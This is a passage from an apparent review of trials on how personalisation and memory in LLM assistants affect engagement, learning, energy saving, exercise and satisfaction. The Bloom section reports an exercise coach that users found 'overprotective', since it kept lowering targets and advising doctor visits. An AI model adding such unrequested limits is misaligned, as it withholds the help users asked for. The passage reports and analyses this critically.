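A profile can also be wrong, and few experiments test what happens then. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, did so with short social-media appeals for cancer charities. They personalised by group persona, sorting people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. GPT-4.5 and human writers each produced generic posts and posts for each group. Each participant saw three posts by GPT-4.5 and three by human writers. Each set of three contained a generic post, one for the participant's own group and one for a very different group. Participants did not know who had written a post or that any had a target audience.

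The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, with 658 and 642 people in the United States. Participants could like or dislike each post, rate how persuasive it was, and donate some of a ten-cent bonus to the charities. The table shows average engagement in the second experiment, where −1 is a dislike and 1 is a like.

| Writer | Generic | Right group | Wrong group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
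| GPT-4.5 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Human | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Correct personalisation did not significantly increase engagement with the AI-written posts, while false personalisation clearly reduced it. The first experiment had the same pattern. Engagement with AI-written posts aimed at the wrong group was 0.32 standard deviations lower than with generic ones and 0.36 lower than with correctly personalised ones. False personalisation also made AI-written posts less persuasive in both experiments. For human-written posts, correct personalisation slightly increased engagement and false personalisation did not significantly reduce it. The human writers may have adapted their posts less obviously, making a mismatch harder to notice.

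These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a profile has to be. In the second experiment, an AI-written post scored 0.03 higher than the generic post when the group was right and 0.19 lower when it was wrong. A charity would therefore have to identify the right group for about 86 per cent of its readers to match the generic post. The threshold could be higher, since the gain may be zero. But the test was unusually harsh, because an older, religious, right-leaning man received a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. One outdated fact in an assistant's memory would probably do less damage.

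The results for donations were different. In the first experiment, correctly personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7 per cent of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent per post. These averages combine AI-written and human-written posts, and the effect of personalisation did not differ significantly between the two. Both experiments used the same AI-written posts, but the second had new human writers who, unlike those in the first, wrote for people like themselves. This may explain why personalisation helped only in the second experiment.

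### What happens after the first session

One session can establish what causes a first impression, and first impressions affect whether people try a product again. But none of these experiments followed participants into a second week, so none could observe a habit. Minutes after participants first saw the app, Ahmed and colleagues measured how strongly they intended to change, but did not measure whether they walked more or used their phones less.

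Novelty could bias the results in either direction. Users may enjoy an app with an elaborate personal theme on the first day but tire of it by the tenth. But much of the value of memory appears only in later sessions, when users no longer have to repeat themselves. If matched messages build rapport slowly, as Hofer and colleagues suggest, a single session would also miss most of that effect.

Lasting benefit is hardest to judge from immediate ratings, because people give high ratings to some traits that may harm them later. The runner can say straight away which reply she likes best, but she may not know for weeks whether the advice was good for her knee. Trials that follow people for days or months can test lasting benefit more directly.

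## Trials in education, health, resource saving and video recommendation

Field trials test an assistant on goals that people already have, such as passing a course, exercising more or using less electricity. They usually last for weeks, long enough for some of the novelty to wear off. Much of the evidence that personalisation raises engagement and motivation comes from such trials, but how much can be learned from them about personalisation depends on the comparison group.

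Suppose one group of runners gets a chatbot that has their training records, and another group gets no chatbot. The difference in how much they run combines two effects:

personalised chatbot − no chatbot = (generic chatbot − no chatbot) + (personalised chatbot − generic chatbot)

Comparing a personalised chatbot with no chatbot measures the effect of personalisation together with everything else a chatbot brings, such as reminders and encouragement. To measure personalisation alone, researchers have to give the comparison group the same chatbot without the personal information, and many trials don't do this.

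### Lessons fitted to a career goal

Mehlan, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Knowledge Transfer Through Generative AI*, compared personalised and standard examples in a trial with 4,003 distance-learning students at a German university. For six weeks in the winter semester of 2024, all the students used Syntea, the university's AI tutor, which teaches course material through conversations about realistic problems. One group stated a career goal, such as emergency nurse or IT project manager, and Syntea adapted its examples to that goal. The other group worked through standard examples on the same topics.

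The main analysis covers the 1,052 students who had at least five sessions. The last two rows of the table instead cover the 825 students with exam results.

| Measure | Standard examples | Career examples | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average session length | 23.1 minutes | 24.3 minutes | 0.37 |
| Sessions per student | 13.1 | 14.2 | 0.09 |
| Sessions completed | 82.4% | 80.8% | 0.15 |
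| Willingness to recommend (0–10) | 8.84 | 9.02 | 0.01 |
| Exam score | 77.7% | 78.5% | not given |
| Days from enrolment to exam | 161 | 149 | 0.40 |

Mehlan and colleagues found only one significant difference with career examples, a small one (0.16 standard deviations) in willingness to recommend the sessions. They still conclude that career examples "substantially" increase engagement, and their abstract lists longer sessions and shorter study time among the results.

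Leaving out students with fewer than five sessions could also bias the comparison, because personalisation could affect who reaches five. The figures for all 4,003 students avoid this problem and show almost no effect. In the career group, 26.2 per cent of students reached five sessions, compared with 26.4 per cent in the standard group. The career group averaged 4.9 sessions and the standard group 4.6, a difference that chance could easily explain given how widely students varied.

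A larger difference appeared before the lessons began. Syntea assigned students at random, yet the career group had 1,700 students and the standard group had 2,303. Mehlan and colleagues suggest that having to enter career information deterred some people. If Syntea assigned equal numbers to each group, about a quarter of the career group left before lessons began, which would outweigh any gain in the table. The remaining students would also no longer be a random half, since those willing to describe their career plans may be keener to study.

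The result for study time has a similar weakness. It includes only students who had finished the course, 241 in the career group and 584 in the standard group, a much more uneven split than in the trial as a whole. If more of the slower students in the career group were still studying, that group's average study time would look too short. The trial also covered only six weeks, while study time averaged about five months.

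The evidence on motivation consists of students' comments. The career group left 1,660, and 74 per cent were positive. Many students said the examples felt relevant to their future work, while others complained that some questions were too far from what the exam would test. Mehlan and colleagues did not analyse the standard group's comments, and that group also rated its sessions highly, so the comments are not enough to tell how much of the enthusiasm was due to the career examples.

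### Podcasts built around a student's interests

An earlier experiment found a clearer effect on learning. In *PAIGE* (2024), Do, Bin Shafqat and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, to turn textbook chapters into podcasts of about 11 minutes. They assigned 180 American college students to a generic podcast, a personalised podcast or the textbook chapter, with 20 students for each combination of format and subject. The study took place in a single session.

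For a personalised podcast, the model received the student's main subject of study, age group, interests and preferred learning style. It used these to write an outline and then a script, which it checked against the textbook. One psychology podcast explained two kinds of reward to a fan of Korean pop music. It described seeing a band live as a primary reward, which people enjoy without learning to, and money as a secondary reward, because it buys the ticket.

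Afterwards, students answered ten multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average number they got right.

| Subject | Generic podcast | Personalised podcast | Textbook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy | 5.9 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Psychology | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Government | 6.1 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Average | 5.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |

Do and colleagues analysed each subject separately because they found that the effect of the format differed significantly between subjects (p < 0.01). In that analysis, personalisation clearly helped only in philosophy. But their reported F of 2.27, with 4 and 171 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, so the case for separating the subjects is weak. Averaged over all three subjects, students with a personalised podcast got one more question right than those with a generic one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance, judging by the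 published standard deviations.

Students rated both kinds of podcast 5.25 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 4.52 for the textbook. Personalisation made the material more memorable, but the gain in enjoyment came from the podcast format. If Do and colleagues had compared only personalised podcasts with textbooks, they could have credited the whole gain to personalisation. A second scale, which included whether the material was motivating, showed no significant differences.

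Several students in the government group said that the links to their interests were irrelevant or distracting, a form of over-personalisation. Do and colleagues suggest that philosophy and psychology are easier than government to connect to other subjects and to popular culture.

The gain in test scores may not last, since students took the quiz minutes after studying one chapter. In the career-goal trial, exam scores on whole courses were nearly the same in both groups. The personalisation also differed. The podcasts used familiar things to explain a concept, while Syntea mostly used a future job as the setting for a task.

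### Personal advice on saving electricity and hot water

The strongest result on behaviour outside the assistant comes from student dormitories. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, recruited 233 students at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They recorded the students' electricity and hot-water use for four weeks, then sent each student a weekly chatbot message for five weeks, from December 2024 to January 2025. There were three groups:

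- The text group got a link to a written report on their own use, with a comparison to similar students.
- The image group got the same report as a picture in the chat.
- The advice group got the picture and suggestions that a language model had written for that student.

To write the suggestions, the software updated a summary of the student from survey answers, recent meter readings, earlier advice and any comments on it. It searched a library of 3,219 public documents on saving energy and water, and one of OpenAI's o1 models generated more ideas. The software chose suggestions that seemed feasible and likely to save the most. The model then placed each one in an everyday situation, such as taking a slightly shorter shower, and described the saving in familiar terms.

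| Measure | Text report | Image report | Image report and advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity saved, compared with baseline | 14.1% | 16.0% | 32.4% |
| Hot water saved, compared with baseline | 4.3% | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| Students who opened a report and replied | 57.1% | 58.2% | 69.7% |

The advice group used significantly less electricity than either of the other groups, about half a kilowatt-hour less per room each day. The gap in total savings between the advice and text groups grew from 8 percentage points after one week to 18 after two, then stayed near 18 to the end, so the effect showed no sign of fading within five weeks. The hot-water result is much weaker, since the advice group used only one litre a day less than the image group, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that turning off an unused light is easier than putting up with a shorter shower.

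The engagement figures are less certain than the electricity savings. With fewer than 80 students in each group, the gap between 69.7 and 58.2 per cent could be due to chance. The results were also mixed. Students in the advice group had shorter chatbot sessions than those in the image group (1.58 minutes against 1.90), but more often sent several replies within two days of a message (44.7 per cent against 38.0) and looked up their own usage (9.4 per cent against 5.0). Their sessions may have been shorter because the message already included suggestions they could act on.

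All three groups had the same chatbot, so simply having one can't explain the electricity savings. However, the trial doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because every group received a personal report and only one received advice. A standard list of tips might have worked as well as suggestions written for each student, but no group received such a list. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a package and can't say which part mattered.

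The measurements have limits too. Students entered their own readings from the university's system, although a pilot study had found no systematic errors in such entries. The researchers excluded students with too many missing or invalid readings from the electricity analysis, which left 169 of the 233. In a survey three months later, students reported they had largely kept up their savings, but nobody checked this against meter readings.

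The advice also cost more than it saved. Running the model cost about $8 per student over five weeks at the prices of the time, while the electricity and water saved were worth about $2. Models have since become cheaper, so the same advice could now save more than it costs.

### An exercise coach that raised app use but not activity

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a much fuller form of personalisation. Bloom is an iPhone app in which a language-model coach called Beebo asks users about their goals, motives and obstacles, then helps them plan each week's exercise. The app uses these conversations and Apple Watch data to write reminders and progress summaries. It also fills the phone's lock screen with a garden that grows as the user completes the plan.

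In May and June 2025, 26 people used Bloom for four weeks, while 28 used a version with no language model. The second group also had the garden, weekly plans and reminders, but they chose activities from a menu and their reminders came from templates. They answered the same questions about their goals, though the app did not use the answers.

| Measure | With the coach | Without the coach |
| --- | --- | --- |
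| Kinds of activity in a weekly plan | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Share of planned exercise completed | 87% | 83% |
| Daily time in the app, first day | 428 seconds | 126 seconds |
| Daily time in the app, last day | 146 seconds | 12 seconds |
| People getting 150 minutes of exercise a week, before | 31% | 41% |
| People getting 150 minutes of exercise a week, during | 74% | 71% |

People with the coach spent 5.6 times as long in the app overall as people without it, and they spent more time on every screen, not only in the chat. Daily use, estimated from fitted trend lines, fell in both groups, to about a third of its initial level among people with the coach and about a tenth among the others.

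This extra engagement did not lead to a measurable gain in activity. Both groups took an average of about 1,700 more steps a day than in the three months before the trial. The increase was 692 steps smaller with the coach, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 1,540 fewer steps to about 155 more, so a large short-term benefit for step counts is unlikely. Activity seemed to hold up better over the four weeks among people with the coach, but this trend was not significant either. Jörke and colleagues designed the study mainly to learn how people used the app and had too few participants to detect small differences.

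The coach may have had more effect on attitudes. On a five-point scale, people's belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with the coach and 0.8 without. Enjoyment of exercise rose by 0.3 points with the coach and 0.2 without, and confidence in their ability to exercise did not change in either group. These differences are mostly small, and the researchers did not test them for significance. They argue that such changes could lead to more exercise later, but the four-week trial was too short to confirm this.

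Bloom does not separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of having a chatbot, because the comparison group had neither. The interviews suggest that both contributed. Participants valued being able to move or swap a workout, and one with foot trouble liked getting a plan that allowed for it. But they attributed their change in attitude mainly to Beebo's gentle, encouraging tone, which a generic chatbot could also have. People in both groups most often said that the plans, garden and reminders kept them exercising, and the comparison group had versions of all three.

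The interviews also include real examples of the problem of the runner with the sore knee. One participant complained that the coach was "overprotective" and kept offering to reduce the exercise. Another was annoyed that it repeatedly advised seeing a doctor after any mention of feeling unwell. A coach that always responds to discomfort by lowering the target avoids pushing an injured runner, but it will frustrate a user who is only tired and wants encouragement to continue.

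### A diet chatbot that was already personal

*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model improves a chatbot that already uses personal data. From May to June 2024, 81 people kept a food diary on their phones and used a diet chatbot for seven weeks. The first group's chatbot had no language model but analysed each person's diary and reported, for example, how their calorie intake had changed over a month. A second group had the same chatbot with its messages rephrased by Llama 3 8B, a small open model. A third group also received counselling from a version of that model trained on responses to people's struggles with food.

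| Average per week, first week → last week | Diary reports only | Rephrased | Rephrased, with counselling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages sent | 23.2 → 9.8 | 24.3 → 10.2 | 27.8 → 13.4 |
| Conversations | 8.1 → 5.2 | 7.7 → 5.6 | 7.5 → 6.3 |
| Days of use | 5.3 → 4.4 | 5.3 → 4.7 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

In every group, people sent fewer than half as many messages in the last week as in the first. The counselling group used the chatbot on slightly more days as the trial went on, a trend that differed significantly from the basic group's. However, the chatbot offered counselling every Friday, which may have prompted an extra day of use. Participants also received weekly vouchers for taking part and were expected to use the chatbot at least five times a week. The reward doubled in the final week, so unpaid use might have fallen further.

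The language model had no consistent effect on diet or mood. Li and colleagues report 33 comparisons between pairs of groups on diet, emotions and engagement, of which two were significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce one or two, so neither is good evidence of an effect.

These results are disappointing for language models but provide little evidence about personalisation. Everyone got the diary reports, which were the most personal part of the chatbot. The counselling responded to problems people described but did not use their food diaries, and some users found it generic. It might do better with a stronger model and access to the diaries.

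The trial also shows that ratings can be a poor predictor of later use. Before it began, 20 people compared the original messages with rephrased ones and preferred the rephrased ones in about 65 per cent of cases. But over seven weeks, the rephrasing did not significantly increase any measure of engagement compared with the basic version.

### Reviews of exercise and stress programmes

The wider research on exercise has the same gap between liking an assistant and becoming more active. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 13 studies, including Bloom. Most of the studies measured what people said about a chatbot or how experts rated its advice. Only three collected objective activity data, and two followed people over a long period.

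Apart from Bloom, the studies with objective data were a 66-person trial of humour and a six-month trial of exercise partners. In the humour trial, a humorous chatbot raised step counts, but a chatbot without the humour did no better than the control condition. Humour is part of the assistant's character, so this gain did not require personalisation. Several of the reviewers had run the exercise-partner trial themselves. Its participants formed a stronger working relationship with AI partners than with human ones, but those with human partners took more steps than those whose AI partner appeared as a cyborg. Overall, the partners did not increase activity compared with the control group, and more than half of the participants dropped out.

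Silacci and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a lasting effect on measured activity is limited and inconsistent. Their review also has limits, because one person selected the studies and extracted the data, and the search covered only two databases. It assesses the effect of using chatbots rather than the effect of personalising them.

*Engagement-Supportive Mechanisms in Stress-Focused Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Maminimini, Piffer and Gabrielli, 2026) addresses personalisation more directly. It reviews 32 studies of stress programmes, 17 of them randomised trials. Nine studies used static tailoring, which fits a programme to the person in advance, and 14 used dynamic adaptation, which adjusts it as new information arrives. Ten offered support through conversation. Many programmes combined several of these features, and few studies measured the effect of each one separately.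 Many studies of AI systems mainly tested whether a programme was practical and acceptable to users, rather than whether it worked better than an alternative.

### Interest profiles in video recommendation

A video service can test personalisation without the complication of a chatbot, because viewers may never know that a language model is involved. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes live tests at Google on a platform with billions of users. The paper's "personas" are user profiles, since each describes one viewer.

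The system works in four steps.

1. Software groups the videos a person has watched into clusters and samples a few titles from each.
2. A small language model, Gemini Nano, describes the interest behind each cluster in words and suggests three related but new topics. Google had trained it to imitate the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.
3. When the person next opens the service, the software picks one existing interest and one new topic at random and searches for matching videos that suit that viewer.
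4. The videos then compete with other candidates in the platform's usual ranking system.

Grouping the videos first made the descriptions more specific. In one example, the model wrote only "bengali tv shows" when given a plain list of titles, but named individual series when the titles were grouped. Grouping may partly remedy the overgeneralisation that SocialPersona found when models inferred interests from whole social-media timelines.

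In a survey of American users who remembered watching the sampled videos, more than 80 per cent said the description matched them very or extremely closely. In a second survey, which compared the descriptions with topics from an existing database, 57 per cent of people preferred the model's descriptions and 20 per cent thought the two equally good.

The live test lasted more than 30 days and compared the usual recommendation system with the same system plus the new profiles. Watch time rose by 0.04 per cent and the number of active users by 0.03 per cent. Both increases were statistically significant, but the extra watch time for each viewer was only about a second and a half per hour. The gains still matter to the company because, as Wang and colleagues point out, small percentages add up across billions of users.

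The comparison group already had highly personalised recommendations, so these figures measure only what a profile in words adds to a system that has years of viewing data, not the total effect of personalisation. Most of the improvement in what Wang and colleagues call satisfied watch time came from casual users, about whom the platform has less data. This fits the tests of group personas, where extra information helped most when the system had little data on the person.

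Once a video appeared on their screen, viewers were 13.6 per cent more likely to watch it if it came from a new topic than if it came from an existing interest. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model found interests that the usual system had missed. But the ranking system showed videos from new topics about 41 per cent less often, so the ones it did show may have been unusually strong candidates. Viewers might watch a smaller share of the model's suggestions if the system showed all of them.

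Wang and colleagues also report that people who watched a video found through their profile visited the platform more often afterwards. This doesn't establish that the profile had a lasting effect, because these people chose to watch the video and may already have been more active users. The increase in active users is better evidence because it comes from comparing everyone in the two randomly divided groups.

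## Conversation trials lasting days to months

Trials that follow conversations for days or months can test whether an assistant becomes more valuable as it accumulates information about the user, which a single session can't. Three randomised trials compared versions of an assistant that differed mainly in how much personal information they received. People did not rate the better-informed version significantly higher for usefulness, likeability or satisfaction in any of the three.

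### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, describe a Google DeepMind trial published in September 2026. Participants talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers set the topics, such as personal boundaries on the third day and planning a difficult conversation on the fifth. Everyone had first completed a survey about their personality, work, values, hobbies and recent life events. There were three groups, assigned at random:

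- The control group's model had no personal information and started afresh each day.
- The memory group's model received a summary of all earlier sessions, updated every night.
- The survey group's model received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the person's survey answers.

Among the 992 people in the analysis, the memory group rated the chatbot as more personalised than the control group did, by an average of 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. The survey group's average rating was 0.94 points above the control group's.

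They did not feel significantly closer to it than the control group did, though. Closeness, which people rated by choosing one of seven pictures of overlapping circles, rose by about 0.15 points per session in every group. Its five-day average was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. Ratings of usefulness and competence also rose, again with no significant difference between groups. The increases therefore seem to come mostly from repeated use rather than personalisation.

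The trial could have missed a small benefit. The researchers planned for 380 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but got about 330. The published figures imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.3 points for memory's effect on closeness, so a large effect is unlikely.

### A first-day difference without any memories

After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist advice from a model that seems to know them before they have built up any rapport.

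That can't be the full explanation, because on the first day the memory group's model had no memories. A more plausible cause, found in a footnote in the paper, is that the groups' models had different instructions. The memory group's system prompt already told the model that it had the user's personal context and that few of its replies should be generic, "because you know so much about the user". It also told the model to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, an instruction missing from the published control prompt.

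In the two personalised groups, the drop was 0.39 points when the model had a real profile and 0.34 when it had none, so the personal data itself may account for only about 0.05 points. People might still have found the model intrusive if it acted as though it had information about them, but the cause would then be the instructions rather than the data. A control group with the same prompt and an empty profile would have shown how much each contributed.

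The instructions differed all week, so they could also have affected the later comparisons, including those that found no difference. For example, wording that made advice less welcome could have hidden a benefit of memory. Willingness to follow advice rose in all three groups, and fastest in the survey group, which had made up about half of its initial shortfall by the fifth day.

### More disclosure with memory

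People may have told the model more about themselves when it had a memory. Software counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in their messages. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. Over the whole week, the memory group averaged 3.34 and the control group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The memory group did not describe its conversations as deeper or more intimate, so people may not have noticed that they were sharing more.

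This result was exploratory, but it complicates the idea that memory saves users from explaining themselves. A model that has yesterday's account of a quarrel can generate a follow-up question, which prompts the user to disclose more, and those details then go into the next summary.

The results on seeking advice from other people are harder to interpret. After the five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable than before asking acquaintances, friends and experts for personal advice. The survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. The result for experts was the only effect of personalisation on a preregistered outcome that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but the researchers had changed the planned analysis for that outcome.

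Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model using questionnaire data feels more like a machine and is therefore less of a substitute for a human adviser. But the survey group felt as close to its chatbot as the other groups did and found it equally friendly and kind, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial can't show that chatbots caused the fall in the other two groups. Spending a week thinking about strained relationships might have had the same effect.

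### Memory and warmth over four weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that tested memory separately from the assistant's manner. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults between April and June 2025. Participants talked to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For half of them, the model received GPT-4o's summaries of their earlier conversations, while for the other half it started afresh each time.

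The researchers also varied the model's warmth using a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal state while it processes text. Adding the vector made the model more like a friend, with humour, simulated emotion and interest in a relationship, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each participant had one of five settings, from −1 to +1, for the whole month. This kind of warmth is part of the assistant's own character, not personalisation.

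The table shows average differences on scales from 0 to 100. The last column compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

| Outcome | Access to past chats | Warm manner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging | No significant effect | +7.4 |
| Likeable | No significant effect | +5.4 |
| Helpful | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +3.0 | +14.5 |
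| AI seems conscious | +4.5 | +11.0 |

People could tell when the model had a memory. Those whose model had one gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember their earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for the others. Yet memory did not make the conversations more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Each memory condition had nearly 1,000 people, and judging by the precision of the warmth comparison, the trial could probably have detected a difference of about three points.

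Memory could still have helped in some conversations without this showing in the average. Half the participants discussed their own feelings and problems, while the other half debated UK policy, where a record of past chats is less useful. The main statistical model does not test whether memory helped one half more than the other.

*MEM-STRESS* (2026), a smaller field study, compares versions of a stress chatbot with and without a memory that included readings from a wearable device. People noticed the memory and found the chatbot more personal, but rated the recommendations from both versions about the same. In both studies, memory changed how people saw the assistant more than how useful they found it.

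Warmth also affected how personalised the model seemed. Among people whose model had no memory, those given a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher for remembering them than those given a cold one. Surveys of "perceived personalization", which some developers use to evaluate memory, may therefore partly measure friendliness.

### How the appeal of warmth wore off

People rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. A one-session experiment would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. In PRISM-X, people also gave higher ratings to relationship-seeking replies, and some of that preference might have faded with longer use.

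Some effects of warmth lasted even as people enjoyed the conversations less. People who used warm models were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended than people who used cold ones, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though their emotional and social health was no better. For 23 per cent of all participants, enjoyment fell over the month while sadness at stopping rose. Kirk and colleagues estimate that warm models caused one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of cold ones. These figures don't measure harmful dependence, because any rise or fall counted, however slight. But the pattern does mean that a wish to keep using an assistant is weak evidence that someone still enjoys it or benefits from it.

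Users can also tire of what an assistant says, as well as how it says it. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports that, over the weeks, several users of an exercise-coaching chatbot came to want deeper discussions and new suggestions. One person kept getting weekend reminders to take stretching breaks, which were suited to days at a desk. The software had not given the model the current day, so the model could not determine when the advice applied. Fixing this required adding the day to the model's context rather than extending its memory.

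### Seven kinds of memory in one diary

*MemUse*, a Kyoto University study by Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026), tested whether giving an assistant a fuller memory makes people more satisfied over several months. From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people wrote to "Luke", a diary companion based on GPT-4.1-mini. They chose their own topics and rated each session from 1 to 7, for a total of 1,872 sessions.

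Software randomly assigned each session one of seven kinds of memory. All seven included a summary, averaging 127 words, of earlier conversations, and one included nothing else. Three added the user's earlier messages (the most important 10 per cent, the most important 50 per cent or all of them), along with Luke's side of the exchange. The other three each added only the ten most relevant items from one of those sets.

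The table shows four measures for each kind of memory. "Recall" is accuracy on three existing tests that ask direct questions about past conversations. "Own facts" is accuracy on similar questions about the diary users' own conversations. "Used in reply" is the share of replies that showed memory of something the user had just mentioned. Satisfaction is measured in standard deviations from each user's average. It is based on 1,270 sessions from the 29 users whose ratings and writing passed the study's quality checks.

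| Memory added to the summary | Recall | Own facts | Used in reply | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.7% | 44.9% | 23.6% | +0.02 |
| Top 10% of messages | 40.4% | 53.0% | 25.0% | +0.05 |
| Top 50% of messages | 65.9% | 72.4% | 25.0% | +0.02 |
| All messages | 70.1% | 78.8% | 22.2% | −0.04 |
| Search of top 10% | 40.6% | 49.2% | 27.8% | +0.04 |
| Search of top 50% | 61.0% | 57.7% | 25.0% | −0.04 |
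| Search of all messages | 63.7% | 62.2% | 26.4% | −0.02 |

Recall more than tripled, but satisfaction did not change. A separate test showed that any effect of added memory on satisfaction was probably smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, though the study had only a 21 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth. Including every message used 22 times as much input text as the summary alone and raised the average reply time from 1.9 to 3.3 seconds.

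Every session included the summary, so this null result applies only to adding further memory. An assistant with no record of the user's job or family might well have scored lower. The design could also miss benefits that build up slowly, because the kind of memory changed from session to session. If a good recollection on Monday made a user trust Luke more, that trust would also raise Tuesday's score, whatever kind of memory Tuesday's session used.

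One reason for the flat ratings is that users seldom referred to the past explicitly. Sumida and colleagues found 147 moments, in about 3.5 per cent of sessions, when a user mentioned or tested Luke's memory or Luke brought up an earlier topic. If good use of memory raised satisfaction by half a standard deviation in those sessions, the average over all sessions would rise by less than 0.02 standard deviations, far too little for this study to detect.

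### Recalling a fact and using it

Even in those rare moments, more memory did not lead to better replies. In one case, Luke had recommended Bruno Mars and four Japanese musicians in earlier sessions. The user later wrote that she would try to relax with the music Luke had suggested. The model had every earlier message in its input, but it replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind, without naming any of the artists. When the researchers gave it the same input and asked which artists it had recommended, it listed all five.

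Sumida and colleagues repeated this comparison for 72 moments when a user referred to something from an earlier session, using 316 questions about the relevant facts. Given all the messages, GPT-4.1-mini answered 78.8 per cent of the questions correctly, but its ordinary replies mentioned only 7.9 per cent of the same facts. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a natural reply would rarely mention every relevant fact and the system prompt asked for one or two sentences.

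A fairer measure is whether the reply showed any memory of the topic, which 22.2 per cent did, but that figure depends heavily on the judge. Across all the kinds of memory, the strict judge, GPT-5.4-nano, credited about 25 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's replies, while the more lenient GPT-5.4 credited 76 per cent. In a check of 56 replies, two people gave credit about as often as the strict judge did, though they did not always agree with it on which ones.

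It is clearer that part of the problem lies in writing the reply rather than in finding the information. In one test, the model listed relevant details from the earlier conversations, then wrote its reply with that list in the input. In 37 of the 48 cases where the list contained the right details, the reply still left them out. Similarly, the runner's assistant might correctly name her training plan if she asked, yet not mention it when she wrote that her knee hurt.

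Newer models make better use of the information available to them. On the same moments, GPT-5.5 showed memory of the topic in 53 per cent of replies with the summary alone and 52 per cent with every message available. Two widely used memory systems, Mem0 and Letta, raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate to 58 and 57 per cent. No users rated these replies, so the effect on user satisfaction is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that people are more satisfied when an assistant uses memory well. In 48 rated sessions where users referred to the past, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher if Luke's reply showed memory of the topic. The model's ability to answer direct questions about the facts was almost unrelated to satisfaction. However, only 11 of the 48 sessions had a reply that showed memory, and the difference was statistically significant in some tests but not others. These replies were also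 not randomly assigned, so they may have been more common in conversations that were already going well.

Bringing up the past unprompted did not have the same association. Luke did this in 64 of the rated sessions, and users took up the topic in only 19 of them. One user, asked how his child's day had gone, replied that he had just had a serious fight with his wife. Eight of the recollections were badly timed, for example because they interrupted a subject the user had just raised. Satisfaction in those sessions was about half a standard deviation below the users' averages, though eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The details in these recollections were mostly correct, so accuracy alone did not make them welcome.

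### Fourteen days with an emotional companion

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, but had no comparison group. Their companion, PAIR, asked people to describe an event, estimated how they felt, and guided them through a short conversation. Every evening, software wrote a summary of up to 150 words for use in later sessions, covering the user's concerns, their corrections and which advice had worked. Nineteen people completed the 14-day trial, with 1,093 sessions between them, and five others withdrew.

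The number of sessions per day showed no clear trend, but people's opening descriptions became about 3.4 per cent shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the two weeks. Their average rating of the conversations' helpfulness rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

Users explained less and got more help, which looks like the effect of a useful memory, but ratings of usefulness also rose in the Google DeepMind trial when the chatbot had no memory. Participants in the PAIR study also gave other reasons for writing less. Some had learned that the companion would ask follow-up questions, so they kept their opening messages short. One shared less after getting repetitive advice.

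In the interviews, users valued PAIR's memory of their experiences but said it sometimes forgot their corrections. Six people felt that it drew on a fixed pool of suggestions. One of them got advice about solitary leisure during a relationship conflict and thought it "would only make things worse". Other users sometimes wanted PAIR to listen without giving any advice. PAIR could not recognise those times from a record of which advice had worked before alone.

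### Paid visits, set topics and older models

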